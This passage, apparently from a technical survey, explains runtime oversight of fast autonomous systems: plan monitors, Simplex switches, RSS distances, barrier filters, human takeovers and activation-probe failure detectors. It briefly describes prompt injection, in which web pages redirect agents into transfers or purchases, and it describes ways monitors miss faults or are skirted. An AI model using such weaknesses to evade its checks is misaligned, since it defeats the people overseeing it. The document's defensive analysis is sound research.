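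Planners therefore consider only part of the tree. The planner in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) branches only over the first few steps and then extends each branch as a single line. In the example, branching for two steps leaves 64 branches. *Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes branching only every few steps. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that other planners use game theory to keep only the responses that would make sense for the other driver, but this assumes that driver is rational. Each shortcut leaves out some futures, and a reviewer should know which. These planners also keep replanning as they drive, so most of the tree is a forecast, like the 6.4-second path.

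A fixed decision rule avoids the race with replanning because nobody changes it during operation. Examples include a small decision tree or a security playbook that lists which machines to cut off after which alerts. Reviewers can spend weeks on the rule, and the system can then apply it in microseconds. A tree that asks at most five yes-or-no questions before reaching a decision has at most 32 paths, few enough for a person to check each one, but a tree that asks up to 20 could have over a million.

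A neural network whose weights no longer change is technically a fixed rule too, and an auditor can rerun it to check whether the system followed it. But nobody can read the weights and tell what the network will do in a new situation, so fixing them early doesn't make an advance review possible. People can review a short, readable rule, but it may work badly in situations its writers did not foresee.

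### A slow planner and a fast controller

Many robots divide the work between two models. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a vision-language model with one to seven billion parameters typically interprets the task 7 to 10 times a second, and a small network turns its guidance into movements 120 to 200 times a second. The small network therefore acts 12 to 29 times for each update from the large one.

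The guidance can be text, such as "pick up the plate", which is easy to read but contains little about the exact position of the hand and nothing about force or timing. A reviewer can approve the goal without learning how close the arm will pass to someone's face. An image of the intended result adds the layout of the scene, but not force or timing. The system in LaST0, by Liu and colleagues, runs at two speeds, but its guidance consists of latent vectors, so it has no plan that a person can review.

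At 7 to 10 updates a second, a new instruction could arrive every 100 to 143 milliseconds, which is no better for a reviewer than the driving model. In practice, an instruction such as "pick up the plate" probably stays the same for several seconds. In *HiMe* (2026), the fast model keeps its current subgoal until it judges that subgoal complete or no longer valid, and only then calls the planner. A designer could have a monitor approve each new subgoal at that point, when the robot may be able to pause safely.

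One objection to two-speed designs is that the slow model's text lags behind the current scene, as already described. *Physical AI* (2026) puts the lag at up to a full update interval, plus the time for computing and communication. The lag is worst when a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra writes the plan as a program. Each call then takes tens of seconds, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*.

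The fast model may also act without using the plan. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, using a system they had built from π0.5. Its planner wrote a series of target positions for the arm, and its controller computed the movements between them. Erasing the targets, with everything else kept the same, changed the movements only 0.6% as much as changing the controller's random starting noise did. The robot succeeded in 91.0% of long tasks with or without the targets. The controller also received the camera images and the instruction, so training had not forced it to use the plan.

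Feeding the target directly into every layer of the controller had the opposite effect. The robot followed the plan so closely that it largely stopped using the images to correct itself, and success fell to 15%. Xie and colleagues then blurred the targets during training, sometimes removed them, and fed them directly into the controller only during the early, coarse part of computing each movement. The effect of erasing a target rose to 42.6% of the effect of new noise. The robot now succeeded in 96.2% of long tasks. Without the targets, its success rate was 7.4 percentage points lower.

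Their original planner was also too slow. On a real two-armed robot it took 1,094 milliseconds to plan about half a second of motion, so the arms moved only 29% of the time. Writing a whole target position in each pass, instead of one number at a time, cut planning time to 125 milliseconds.

Unlike reasoning text, a plan can be useful for oversight even if the robot ignores it. If a separate check stops the robot whenever it strays from the plan, the robot has to stay within what the reviewer approved, and the overseer doesn't need to know whether the plan caused the movement.

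### Checking the action against the plan

When the plan is a path, a monitor can simply measure the distance between the machine's actual and planned positions at each moment and raise an alarm if it exceeds a tolerance. European drone rules follow this pattern in designated airspace. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) requires operators to request authorisation before each flight and keep to it within set deviation thresholds. A conformance monitoring service lets operators check their compliance during the flight, although each member state decides whether to provide it, according to Imibo's *Regulation 2021/664 U-space Regulatory Framework*.

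A plan made of separate steps can fail in more ways. *Smart Contracts for Multiagent Plan Execution in Untrusted Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) points out that a machine may skip a step, take steps out of order, begin one before its conditions hold, or report a step as finished when it isn't. The monitor needs its own sensors or records to catch a false report. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) defines an agent as committed to a plan only while every action it takes belongs to the plan and follows all the earlier ones in order. A monitor can therefore treat the first action that breaks this pattern as a warning, without waiting for the plan to fail.

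When a machine departs from its plan, the right response depends on the machine. A robot arm can often stop and request a new plan, while a car on a motorway needs a fallback that takes it out of traffic. Some departures are good, so stopping isn't always right. If a child runs into the road, the car should abandon its plan, but a check that measures only distance from the plan can't distinguish that from a fault.

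Designers can permit some departures from the plan in advance. For example, a car might always be allowed to brake harder than planned but not to leave its lane. Perseverance's plan fixed the waypoints, and the rover's navigation system could steer around obstacles between them. A plan that permits more departures causes fewer false alarms, but a reviewer learns less from it.

### Agents that plan before they look

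Language-model agents that work on computers usually choose each action after reading the result of the last one. This lets them adapt, but also lets a malicious web page redirect them, as in the earlier bank-transfer example. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes an alternative called *plan-then-execute*, in which one component writes the whole plan, another can inspect it, and a third carries it out step by step.

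*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, a web agent of this type. Baya turns the user's request into a Python program before it opens the live website. Text from the site can fill in values or select a branch that the program already contains, but it can't add an operation. If the program has no step that transfers money, no web page can make it transfer any. When a program fails, the planning model repairs it using the code and a restricted error report, without seeing any content from the site.

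| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 s |
| Step-by-step agent with the site's programming interface | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 s |
| Step-by-step agent with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 s |

The protection is incomplete, even with a result of zero. A dishonest seller could still trick Baya into buying a counterfeit, because the program includes a purchase and the seller's text influences the choice of item. Chow and colleagues also had to write out each website's available operations by hand.

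Some tasks can't be planned this way, such as opening an email from the boss and doing whatever it asks. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no tasks of this type in the benchmark, but such tasks are common in office work. For these, an agent can plan in stages. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compares cautious agents, which plan only as far as known facts allow, with bolder ones, which fill the gaps with assumptions and plan all the way to the goal. The bolder agents replan when an action is rejected. They give a reviewer the whole plan at once, but some of it may rest on guesses. The cautious agents' plans are more reliable but need a new review at every stage.

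Baya's 327 seconds would be far too long for a decision with a deadline. But the finished program can run without a language model if the task doesn't need one to interpret what the program finds. An organisation that knows which emergencies it must handle could write and review such programs in advance, so that only their running time counts against the deadline.

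## Hard limits and emergency stops

A safety envelope sets out only what a system must not do, such as drive too close to the car ahead, whereas a precommitted plan specifies its actions. The limits apply whatever the model's reasons are, so enforcing them doesn't require the model to write anything. Familiar examples are caps on the speed and force of a robot arm, or on the size of an order in automated trading.

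### Switching while recovery is still possible

The *Simplex architecture* is a common design for this. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, which performs well and normally runs the machine
- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers can analyse
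- a monitor, which checks the state of the machine and switches to the simple controller when danger is near

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. One of the machines Nesti and colleagues tested balances a pole on a rotating arm. The simple controller can't steady the pole if it leans too far or falls too fast, so they calculated a region of states from which recovery is guaranteed and used its boundary to decide when to switch. For a small rover, whose surroundings are harder to describe in equations, they instead set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a third method, which is to calculate during operation where the machine could go next.

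Engineers can usually prove that recovery is possible for only some of the states from which the machine could recover, so the monitor sometimes takes control from the model when the machine is in no danger. Switching rapidly back and forth between the two controllers can itself make the machine unstable. One remedy is to return control to the model only when the machine is well inside the safe region.

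The same switch also hands control to the simple controller when the neural network's answer is late. Nesti and colleagues ran both controllers on one chip but isolated them from each other, so that a delay or a cyberattack on the network's side would not affect the simple controller.

### A safe following distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, applies similar thinking to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, took common-sense rules, such as not hitting another car from behind, and turned them into distances that a computer can check. For two cars going the same way in one lane, the smallest safe gap is:

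d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − v₂² ÷ (2B)

If the result is negative, d is zero. The symbols are:

- d, the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead
- v₁ and v₂, the speeds of the rear car and the car ahead
- ρ, the response time before the rear car starts to brake
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during the response time
- b, the least braking the rear car will then apply
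- B, the hardest braking the rear car expects from the car ahead

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes hard just as the rear car speeds up. During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the car ahead stops in 25. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

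When the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking within the response time and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never hit the one ahead, provided the car ahead never reverses or brakes harder than B. They don't promise the car will avoid all accidents, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from driving into it.

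In the formula, ρ is the response time, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds reduces the safe gap from 40 metres to 28. The choice of B, the hardest the car ahead is assumed to brake, matters even more. If that car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 65 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn would disrupt normal traffic. But if B is set at 8 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², a gap of 40 metres is about five metres too short in the worst case. The researchers want regulators to set these values because each one is an assumption about how other people drive.

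The formula accounts only for braking. *ScenePilot* (2026) points out that a car may still be able to steer around an obstacle when it can no longer stop in time.

### Correcting a command

A Simplex monitor replaces the model's command completely. A *control barrier function* allows a smaller correction. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit, for example the distance between a robot's hand and a wall. The filter then enforces:

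rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The positive number α sets how quickly the machine may approach the limit. If α is 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 50 centimetres from the wall, but at only 0.2 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the theorem that a system obeying this rule never leaves the safe set. The filter picks the command closest to the model's output among those that satisfy the rule, so a command that already satisfies it passes through unchanged. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states this calculation in compact form.

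*Shielding* is a related method for rules about sequences of events, such as never entering a junction before the light has turned green. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduces an algorithm that builds a shield from the rules and a simplified model of the environment. The shield blocks any action that would break a rule. The shield doesn't depend on how the learning system works, but somebody has to supply a rough model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. In most of the paper's experiments, the shielded systems also learned better.

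### Why limits suit fast systems

These checks are fast because they use a few formulas instead of a large model. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex switch for a mobile robot. The switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, under a tenth of the control cycle. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, ran a barrier filter on a laptop processor. 99% of its checks took no more than 2.2 milliseconds, while the robot model it checked needed 177 milliseconds per call.

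Because the limits are short formulas, people can also check them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), for instance, formally verifies the RSS distance rules.

A third advantage is that the limit doesn't depend on the model. It applies to any action that would cross it, whether the cause is a mistake, a learned shortcut or a concealed aim. Developers can also replace the model without rewriting the limit, though they would need to test the two together again.

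### Filters around learned models

Recent experiments show how much such filters reduce collisions and what drawbacks they have. Agarwal put a barrier filter around π0.5, the robot model from the chunking tests. The arm had to finish a task without disturbing a nearby object, which was moving in five of the six test conditions. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests a set of checks around a driving model called SparseDriveV2, on simulated routes with unusual hazards. The table shows the effect of adding each component in turn.

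| System | Collisions | Tasks or routes completed | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, no filter | 65.6% of runs | 62.9% | none |
| Robot arm with barrier filter | 27.3% of runs | 61.4% | about a quarter of steps |
| Driving model alone | 0.445 per route | 63.4% | none |
| With rule-based check | 0.095 per route | 60.0% | not reported |
| With corrected object detection | 0.050 per route | 74.0% | 54 per km |
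| With recovery planning | 0.145 per route | 83.4% | 20 per km |

Agarwal counted a collision whenever the object moved by more than a millimetre. When only recorded contact between robot and object is counted, the collision rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. A physical arm with a similar filter touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs, compared with 11 of 16 without the filter. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

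When the robot avoided the object, it often failed the task. In a separate set of tests with stationary objects, the share of runs that were safe but unsuccessful rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that a correction can cause such failures by moving the robot into a position unlike any in its training data. The paper's remedy is to train the model on more varied demonstrations, so that it can continue from wherever the filter leaves the robot.

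In driving, the rule-based check alone removed nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but the car finished slightly fewer routes. When the check rejected every path the model proposed, the car could only brake. Recovery planning lets a language model choose another manoeuvre, such as reversing or going around a blockage, which the same rules check before the car carries it out. With this addition, the car finished many more routes but had more collisions than when it simply braked. The language model takes seconds to decide, and this delay is acceptable only because the system consults it when every path the ordinary model proposes has been rejected.

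A simpler filter, which braked whenever the RSS distance was too short, did worse. On a subset of the routes, it reduced the completion rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, although the overall driving score rose slightly.

At 54 interventions per kilometre, the car was interrupted about every 18 metres. The routes were deliberately difficult, and the figure doesn't separate necessary interventions from needless ones. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) measures needless interventions by a check meant to catch bad decisions before a car commits to them. In almost six minutes of ordinary city driving, the check triggered twice, or 0.34 times a minute. In eight minutes on motorways, which were unlike the data it was designed for, it triggered 60 times, or 7.5 times a minute. A car that braked for no reason that often, about every eight seconds, would be dangerous to follow. The city and motorway recordings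 used different sampling rates, so their trigger rates are only roughly comparable.

Monitors can avoid false alarms in more controlled settings. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests a monitor that makes a robot arm stop and lock its joints. The monitor raised no alarms in the fault-free runs. When the researchers let the 180 faulty runs continue without the stop, 83 left the safe set.

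A safety switch can also contribute nothing. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the Simplex monitor around a driving VLA never activated its switch during the tests, and all of the monitor's effect came from ordinary caps on steering and throttle. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore asks researchers to report when such a mechanism activates, how often, and how it affects progress and comfort.

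### Harms the limit misses

A limit prevents only the harm it describes. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated vehicle faulty instructions, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs, because the vehicle was driving safely while following the faulty instructions. The vehicle completed its mission in 44% of the runs, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed detected 59% of the faults and raised the success rate to 73%.

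A hard limit can also leave parts of a robot unguarded. Agarwal's filter guards the gripper, wrist and forearm, but not the elbow or upper arm. In the tests with stationary objects, the robot had collisions in 31% of runs when the filter guarded only the end of the arm, and in 25% when it also guarded the wrist and forearm. Similarly, a cap on order size would fail to stop a trading model that manipulates prices with many small orders.

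The limit also needs accurate information. A rule about following distance is useless if the sensors miss the car ahead. In one of Agarwal's moving-object tests, the arm had collisions in 18% of runs when the filter was given the object's exact shape and position, 22% when it tracked the object by camera and 30% when it used only the object's starting position. In six of 624 runs, the system identified the wrong object as the hazard and guarded against that one instead. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) also finds that filters work more reliably with true positions than with camera images.

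A filter may be independent of the model's reasoning but still share a camera or a detection network with the model, so that one error can make both fail. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that running two copies of the same system doesn't solve this, because they can have the same design faults. A backup that uses a different kind of sensor or algorithm offers better protection.

### When stopping is dangerous

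The last requirement is a safe fallback. For a robot arm, this can be as simple as stopping, but a walking robot that cuts power to its legs will fall over. A car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle.

On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, China. Some passengers remained inside for up to 90 minutes, as Spooky (2026) reported in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*, on the website Oddity Central. Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. The cause was unclear, and a safety mechanism may not have been involved. But an emergency stop that halted the cars in the same places would have left passengers in the same danger. The incident also shows how a shared fault can stop a whole fleet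 at once.

A filter can also fail to find a command that satisfies all of its constraints. When this happens, Agarwal's filter carries out the model's original command, which leaves the arm unprotected. Agarwal lists a safe fallback as future work. A fallback that takes a car out of traffic has to detect the road and steer, so it is more complex and harder to verify than one that only brakes.

### Whether a person can be the emergency stop

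Many designs rely on a person when the automation reaches its limits. That person can either approve each action before it happens, as the engineers did with the Mars rover's route, or supervise while the system acts, with the power to stop it. If the person stops paying attention, a system that needs approval waits, but a supervised one keeps acting.

Nobody can approve ten driving decisions a second, so a person can only supervise and take over when necessary. Taking over requires more time than many emergencies allow. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control from an automated car. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. One analysis in the review covers 520 takeover cases, with mean times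 from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In 2.72 seconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 54 metres, and a driving model makes about 27 decisions.

With a response time of 2.72 seconds and the other values unchanged, the RSS formula would give a safe gap of 118 metres instead of 40. Even that would be too short for many drivers, some of whom take far longer than average to respond. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of non-urgent takeovers in which times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

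How quickly drivers take over also depends on circumstances such as traffic. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Much of this evidence comes from simulators, and results can differ in real cars. In data from four manufacturers, the average across 1,143 takeovers was 1.14 seconds. An earlier warning generally helps, but if it comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

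The danger can continue after a human takes control. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision (the time until impact if neither car changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest 1.2 seconds after the switch. The takeovers didn't necessarily make matters worse, since drivers often intervene because a gap is already closing, but the results do mean that an automatic limit should stay active during the handover.

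A car could try to predict when its driver will need to step in. *BATON* (2026) tests such predictions on recorded drives. When allowed one false alarm an hour, the best model predicted only 28% of takeovers, typically three seconds ahead, which is barely longer than the average takeover time.

### Attention and over-reliance

In takeover studies, the system usually signals a person to take control, but a supervisor may also have to notice a danger that the system has failed to detect. This requires steady attention, which is hard to maintain when the supervisor rarely has to intervene.

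The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two trials that each lasted a month. In the first, 29 people drove a Volvo that could keep its lane and speed. All three groups of drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation than without it. One group was distracted for more than 30% of the time the automation was on. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) also found this in an earlier phase of the work, described in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*.

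In the second trial, 14 people drove a Tesla for a total of about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car checked their attention through a sensor in the steering wheel and issued 3,858 warnings. In the fourth week, drivers triggered 26% more initial reminders per mile than in the first, but 64% fewer escalated to stronger warnings. Drivers had learned to stop the reminders quickly, usually by nudging the wheel, and then went back to what they were doing. They also looked away from the road more often around the time of each warning.

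Both samples were small, and the cars dated from 2017 and 2020, so the exact rates may not apply to newer systems that track the driver's eyes. The design of the controls also affects whether people step in. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to sharing the steering with the system were more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers used to automation that switches off when they steer. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that the safety case for a supervised car should therefore include its driver monitoring and interface as well as its driving model.

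People are poorly suited to preventing a collision two seconds away, and even less suited to stopping a trading system, which could place thousands of orders before anyone reached the kill switch. They are more useful after an automatic fallback has dealt with the immediate danger, when there is time to decide whether the system should resume. Remote assistants for driverless cars can work this way if there are enough of them. If 100 cars stop at once, as they did in Wuhan, a handful of assistants can't help them all quickly.

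## Monitors that read a model's activations

A safety envelope acts only when a command is about to cross a limit, but a robot arm that has lost its grip on a mug may fail while staying within every limit. The model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes to choose each action, may show earlier that something has gone wrong. A monitor can read them even when the model has no time to write.

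### How a probe works

The simplest activation monitor is a *linear probe*. Developers build one in four steps:

1. Run the system many times and save the activations behind each decision. At one layer of the network these might be a list of 2,048 numbers, called h.
2. Label each list, for example 1 if the robot was failing and 0 if it wasn't.
3. Find a list of 2,048 weights, w, and a single number, b, that make the score w·h + b high for the failures and low for everything else. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
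4. While the system runs, compute the score for each decision and raise an alarm when:

σ(w·h + b) > threshold

The *sigmoid* function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. A score of −3 becomes 0.05, 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.95. A result of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that 95% of such cases fail, so developers have to choose the threshold using separate data.

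A weighted sum can be enough because the large model has already interpreted the images. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a robot failure detector that works across many tasks, plotted a robot model's activations during ten simulated tasks. Activations from failing runs gathered in the same region, even when the tasks had different objects and instructions.

A probe that multiplies and adds 2,048 pairs of numbers needs about 4,100 operations. A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a separate monitor with two billion parameters would need about four billion, a million times as many. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that even a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs only about 377,000 operations per token.

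*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe ran in 0.026 milliseconds, while a separate four-billion-parameter monitor took 550 milliseconds on the same GPU. A driving model with a 100-millisecond deadline would have no time for the separate monitor, but the probe would use less than 0.03% of the deadline. Nearly all the time left after the model computed its action would be available for intervening.

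### Learning from failed runs

Researchers have tested this idea mostly by predicting when a robot arm will fail at its task. The simplest way to label the data is to record whole runs and note which failed. *SAFE* uses such labels to train small neural networks that read the last layer's activations. For tests on a real arm, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks.

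A common measure for such detectors is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four simulated tests, the two versions of the detector averaged 0.81 and 0.82 on tasks they were trained on, and 0.78 and 0.77 on new tasks. They added less than a millisecond to each decision.

Labelling whole runs creates a problem, though. A robot may pick up a carrot perfectly and then miss the bowl, and a detector that learns from the whole run as one failure also learns that the good grasp was a failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, avoid this without asking anyone to mark when each failure began. Their detector also reads activations, and its training has two goals:

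- The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful one.
- Within a failed run, scores should be higher on average after the sharpest jump than before it.

The detector's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, ranged from 71% to 89% on new simulated tasks, depending on the robot model. On two new tasks with a real arm it was 91% and 97%, but from only 40 runs per task. Training the same detector with every moment of a failed run labelled as a failure lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points. The detector takes a millisecond per step. A general-purpose vision-language model that watched the same simulated runs took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate.

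### Learning from successful runs

Failed runs are expensive to collect, and on a real machine they can be dangerous. Bhardwaj and colleagues train their probe only on successes. For each moment of a successful run, the label is the share of the run that remains, which a computer can fill in automatically. During operation, the monitor compares two numbers:

lag = share remaining according to the probe − share that should remain by now

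Suppose a task normally takes 20 seconds. After 15 seconds, a quarter of it should remain. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the robot is 35 percentage points behind. The monitor raises an alarm if this gap exceeds its threshold. A robot that is slow but not failing can also trigger the alarm.

On simulated tasks the probe had an AUROC of 0.91, and 0.90 on tasks left out of its training. *SAFE*'s better version scored 0.93 and 0.90 on the same runs, using 300 recorded failures. On a real robot arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the probe averaged 0.78 at separating good moments from bad ones. For pouring coffee beans it scored 0.26, much worse than guessing. But versions trained without that task scored 0.84 on it, and each task had only 20 runs, so the figures for individual tasks are probably not very reliable.

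*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also uses no examples of failures. It combines two detectors, one for activations and one for actions. The activation detector measures how far the current activations are from those in the robot's training data, allowing for how much each activation normally varies. A large distance means the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

The action detector compares the start of each new chunk of movements with the unused end of the previous one. If the two keep differing, the robot has probably stopped following a coherent plan. Because this detector needs only the planned movements, an overseer without access to the model's internals could use it.

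The activation detector tended to raise alarms earlier and was better at catching robots that repeated the same failed movement. The action detector was better when the robot moved jerkily. When the two are used together, either can raise the alarm, but this isn't always better than using one alone. On a kitchen task with the robot model π0.5, the action detector alone scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, while the pair scored 0.74. Running both detectors added 1 millisecond to one robot model's running time of 77 milliseconds and 3 milliseconds to another's 136.

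### How much warning they give

An alarm is of little use if it comes after the robot has already failed. The progress probe had caught none of the failed runs a quarter of the way through, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end, at a setting that gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Some delay is inherent in the method because a robot needs time to fall behind.

Park and colleagues had an AI model mark the start of each failure on video. When their detector caught a failure, the alarm came an average of 2 to 8% of the run before that moment. In a 30-second task, that would be 0.6 to 2.4 seconds, which is enough time to pause a robot arm but too little for many people to take over. One version of the *SAFE* detector was late in three of the four tests, once by 27% of the run. This version adds up its scores during the run, so the total tends to be highest near the end.

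In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter test, counting an alarm only if it comes no later than the failure. They suspected that probes trained on the aftermath of failures learn to recognize a failed scene instead of what leads to one, so they trained theirs only on the moments before. In simulation, this caught more failures in time than the other labelling methods they tried.

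Their score is the average share of failures caught in time as the false-alarm rate varies from 0 to 40%. An alarm that went off at random would score at most about 20%. With a real arm, their probe scored 48% on familiar tasks but only 26% on new ones, which is barely better than chance. These results are much less encouraging than the accuracy figures for whole runs.

All the accuracy figures in the table come from simulation except those for VLA-FAIL and the lowest one for Podolinsky and colleagues. The measures differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors.

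| Detector | Reads | Learns from | Accuracy on new tasks | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Activations | Successes and failures | AUROC 0.77–0.78 | Under 1 ms |
| Hide-and-Seek (Park and colleagues) | Activations | Successes and failures | Balanced accuracy 71–89% | 1 ms |
| VLA-TuG (Podolinsky and colleagues) | Activations | Successes and failures | 26–48% caught in time | 0.12 ms |
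| Progress Probes (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | Activations | Successes | AUROC 0.90 | 0.026 ms |
| VLA-FAIL (Seligmann and colleagues) | Activations and actions | Successes | Familiar tasks only: 0.63–1.00 on the combined measure | 1–3 ms |

### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. *Conformal calibration* is a way to choose the threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. In its simplest form, it works like this:

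1. Collect successful runs that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
2. Write down the highest score in each run and sort these from lowest to highest.
3. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, set the threshold at the 95th score.

A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the old runs, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

This reasoning needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but the new run must come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. The method also needs enough runs:

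lowest false-alarm rate = 1 ÷ (calibration runs + 1)

Supporting a rate of 1% takes 99 runs, and supporting 0.1% takes 999. Park and colleagues had 12 runs for each group of tasks on their real arm, which would support no rate below about 8%.

Both *SAFE* and Park and colleagues use a version in which the threshold changes during the run, because even a successful run may look riskier while the robot is grasping something than while it is moving towards it. One group of successful runs supplies the average score at each moment and the usual spread around it. A second group determines how many spreads above the average the threshold has to be:

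threshold at time t = average score at t + multiplier × spread at t

These methods limit only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy them. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore let the operator set both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time. Before the robot is put to work, their procedure looks for a threshold that meets both targets with 90% confidence, and gives none if it can't find one. This happened in four to seven of 14 tests, depending on the targets.

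When it gave a threshold, both targets held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86% of cases, because the new runs came from a different mix. Thresholds from standard conformal methods met that target in at most 21% of cases.

### False alarms add up

A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If its monitor wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of them, the result is:

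36,000 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour

That is one every 100 seconds. Reducing it to one per eight-hour shift would require a rate of about 0.00035% per decision.

The conformal guarantee covers whole runs instead of single decisions, which makes the false-alarm rates sound better than they are. Park and colleagues report their main results at permitted false-alarm rates of 15 to 25% of successful runs. At those rates, a robot arm that successfully finished one task a minute could stop for no reason 9 to 15 times an hour.

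It also matters how often failures really happen. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out what an alarm means:

share of alarms that are real = f × c ÷ (f × c + (1 − f) × a)

The progress probe caught 64% of failures and raised false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Half of the runs in that test were failures, so about 93% of alarms would be real. If one run in 100 failed, 11% would be real, and if one in 1,000 failed, about 1% would be. As the robot improves, a larger share of alarms will be false, and people who see dozens of false alarms for each real one will probably start to ignore them.

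Requiring two alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, and an error on one will often recur on the next. With independent errors, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would fall to one in a million, or one false alarm every 28 hours. Waiting for a second alarm also delays the response to every real one by a cycle.

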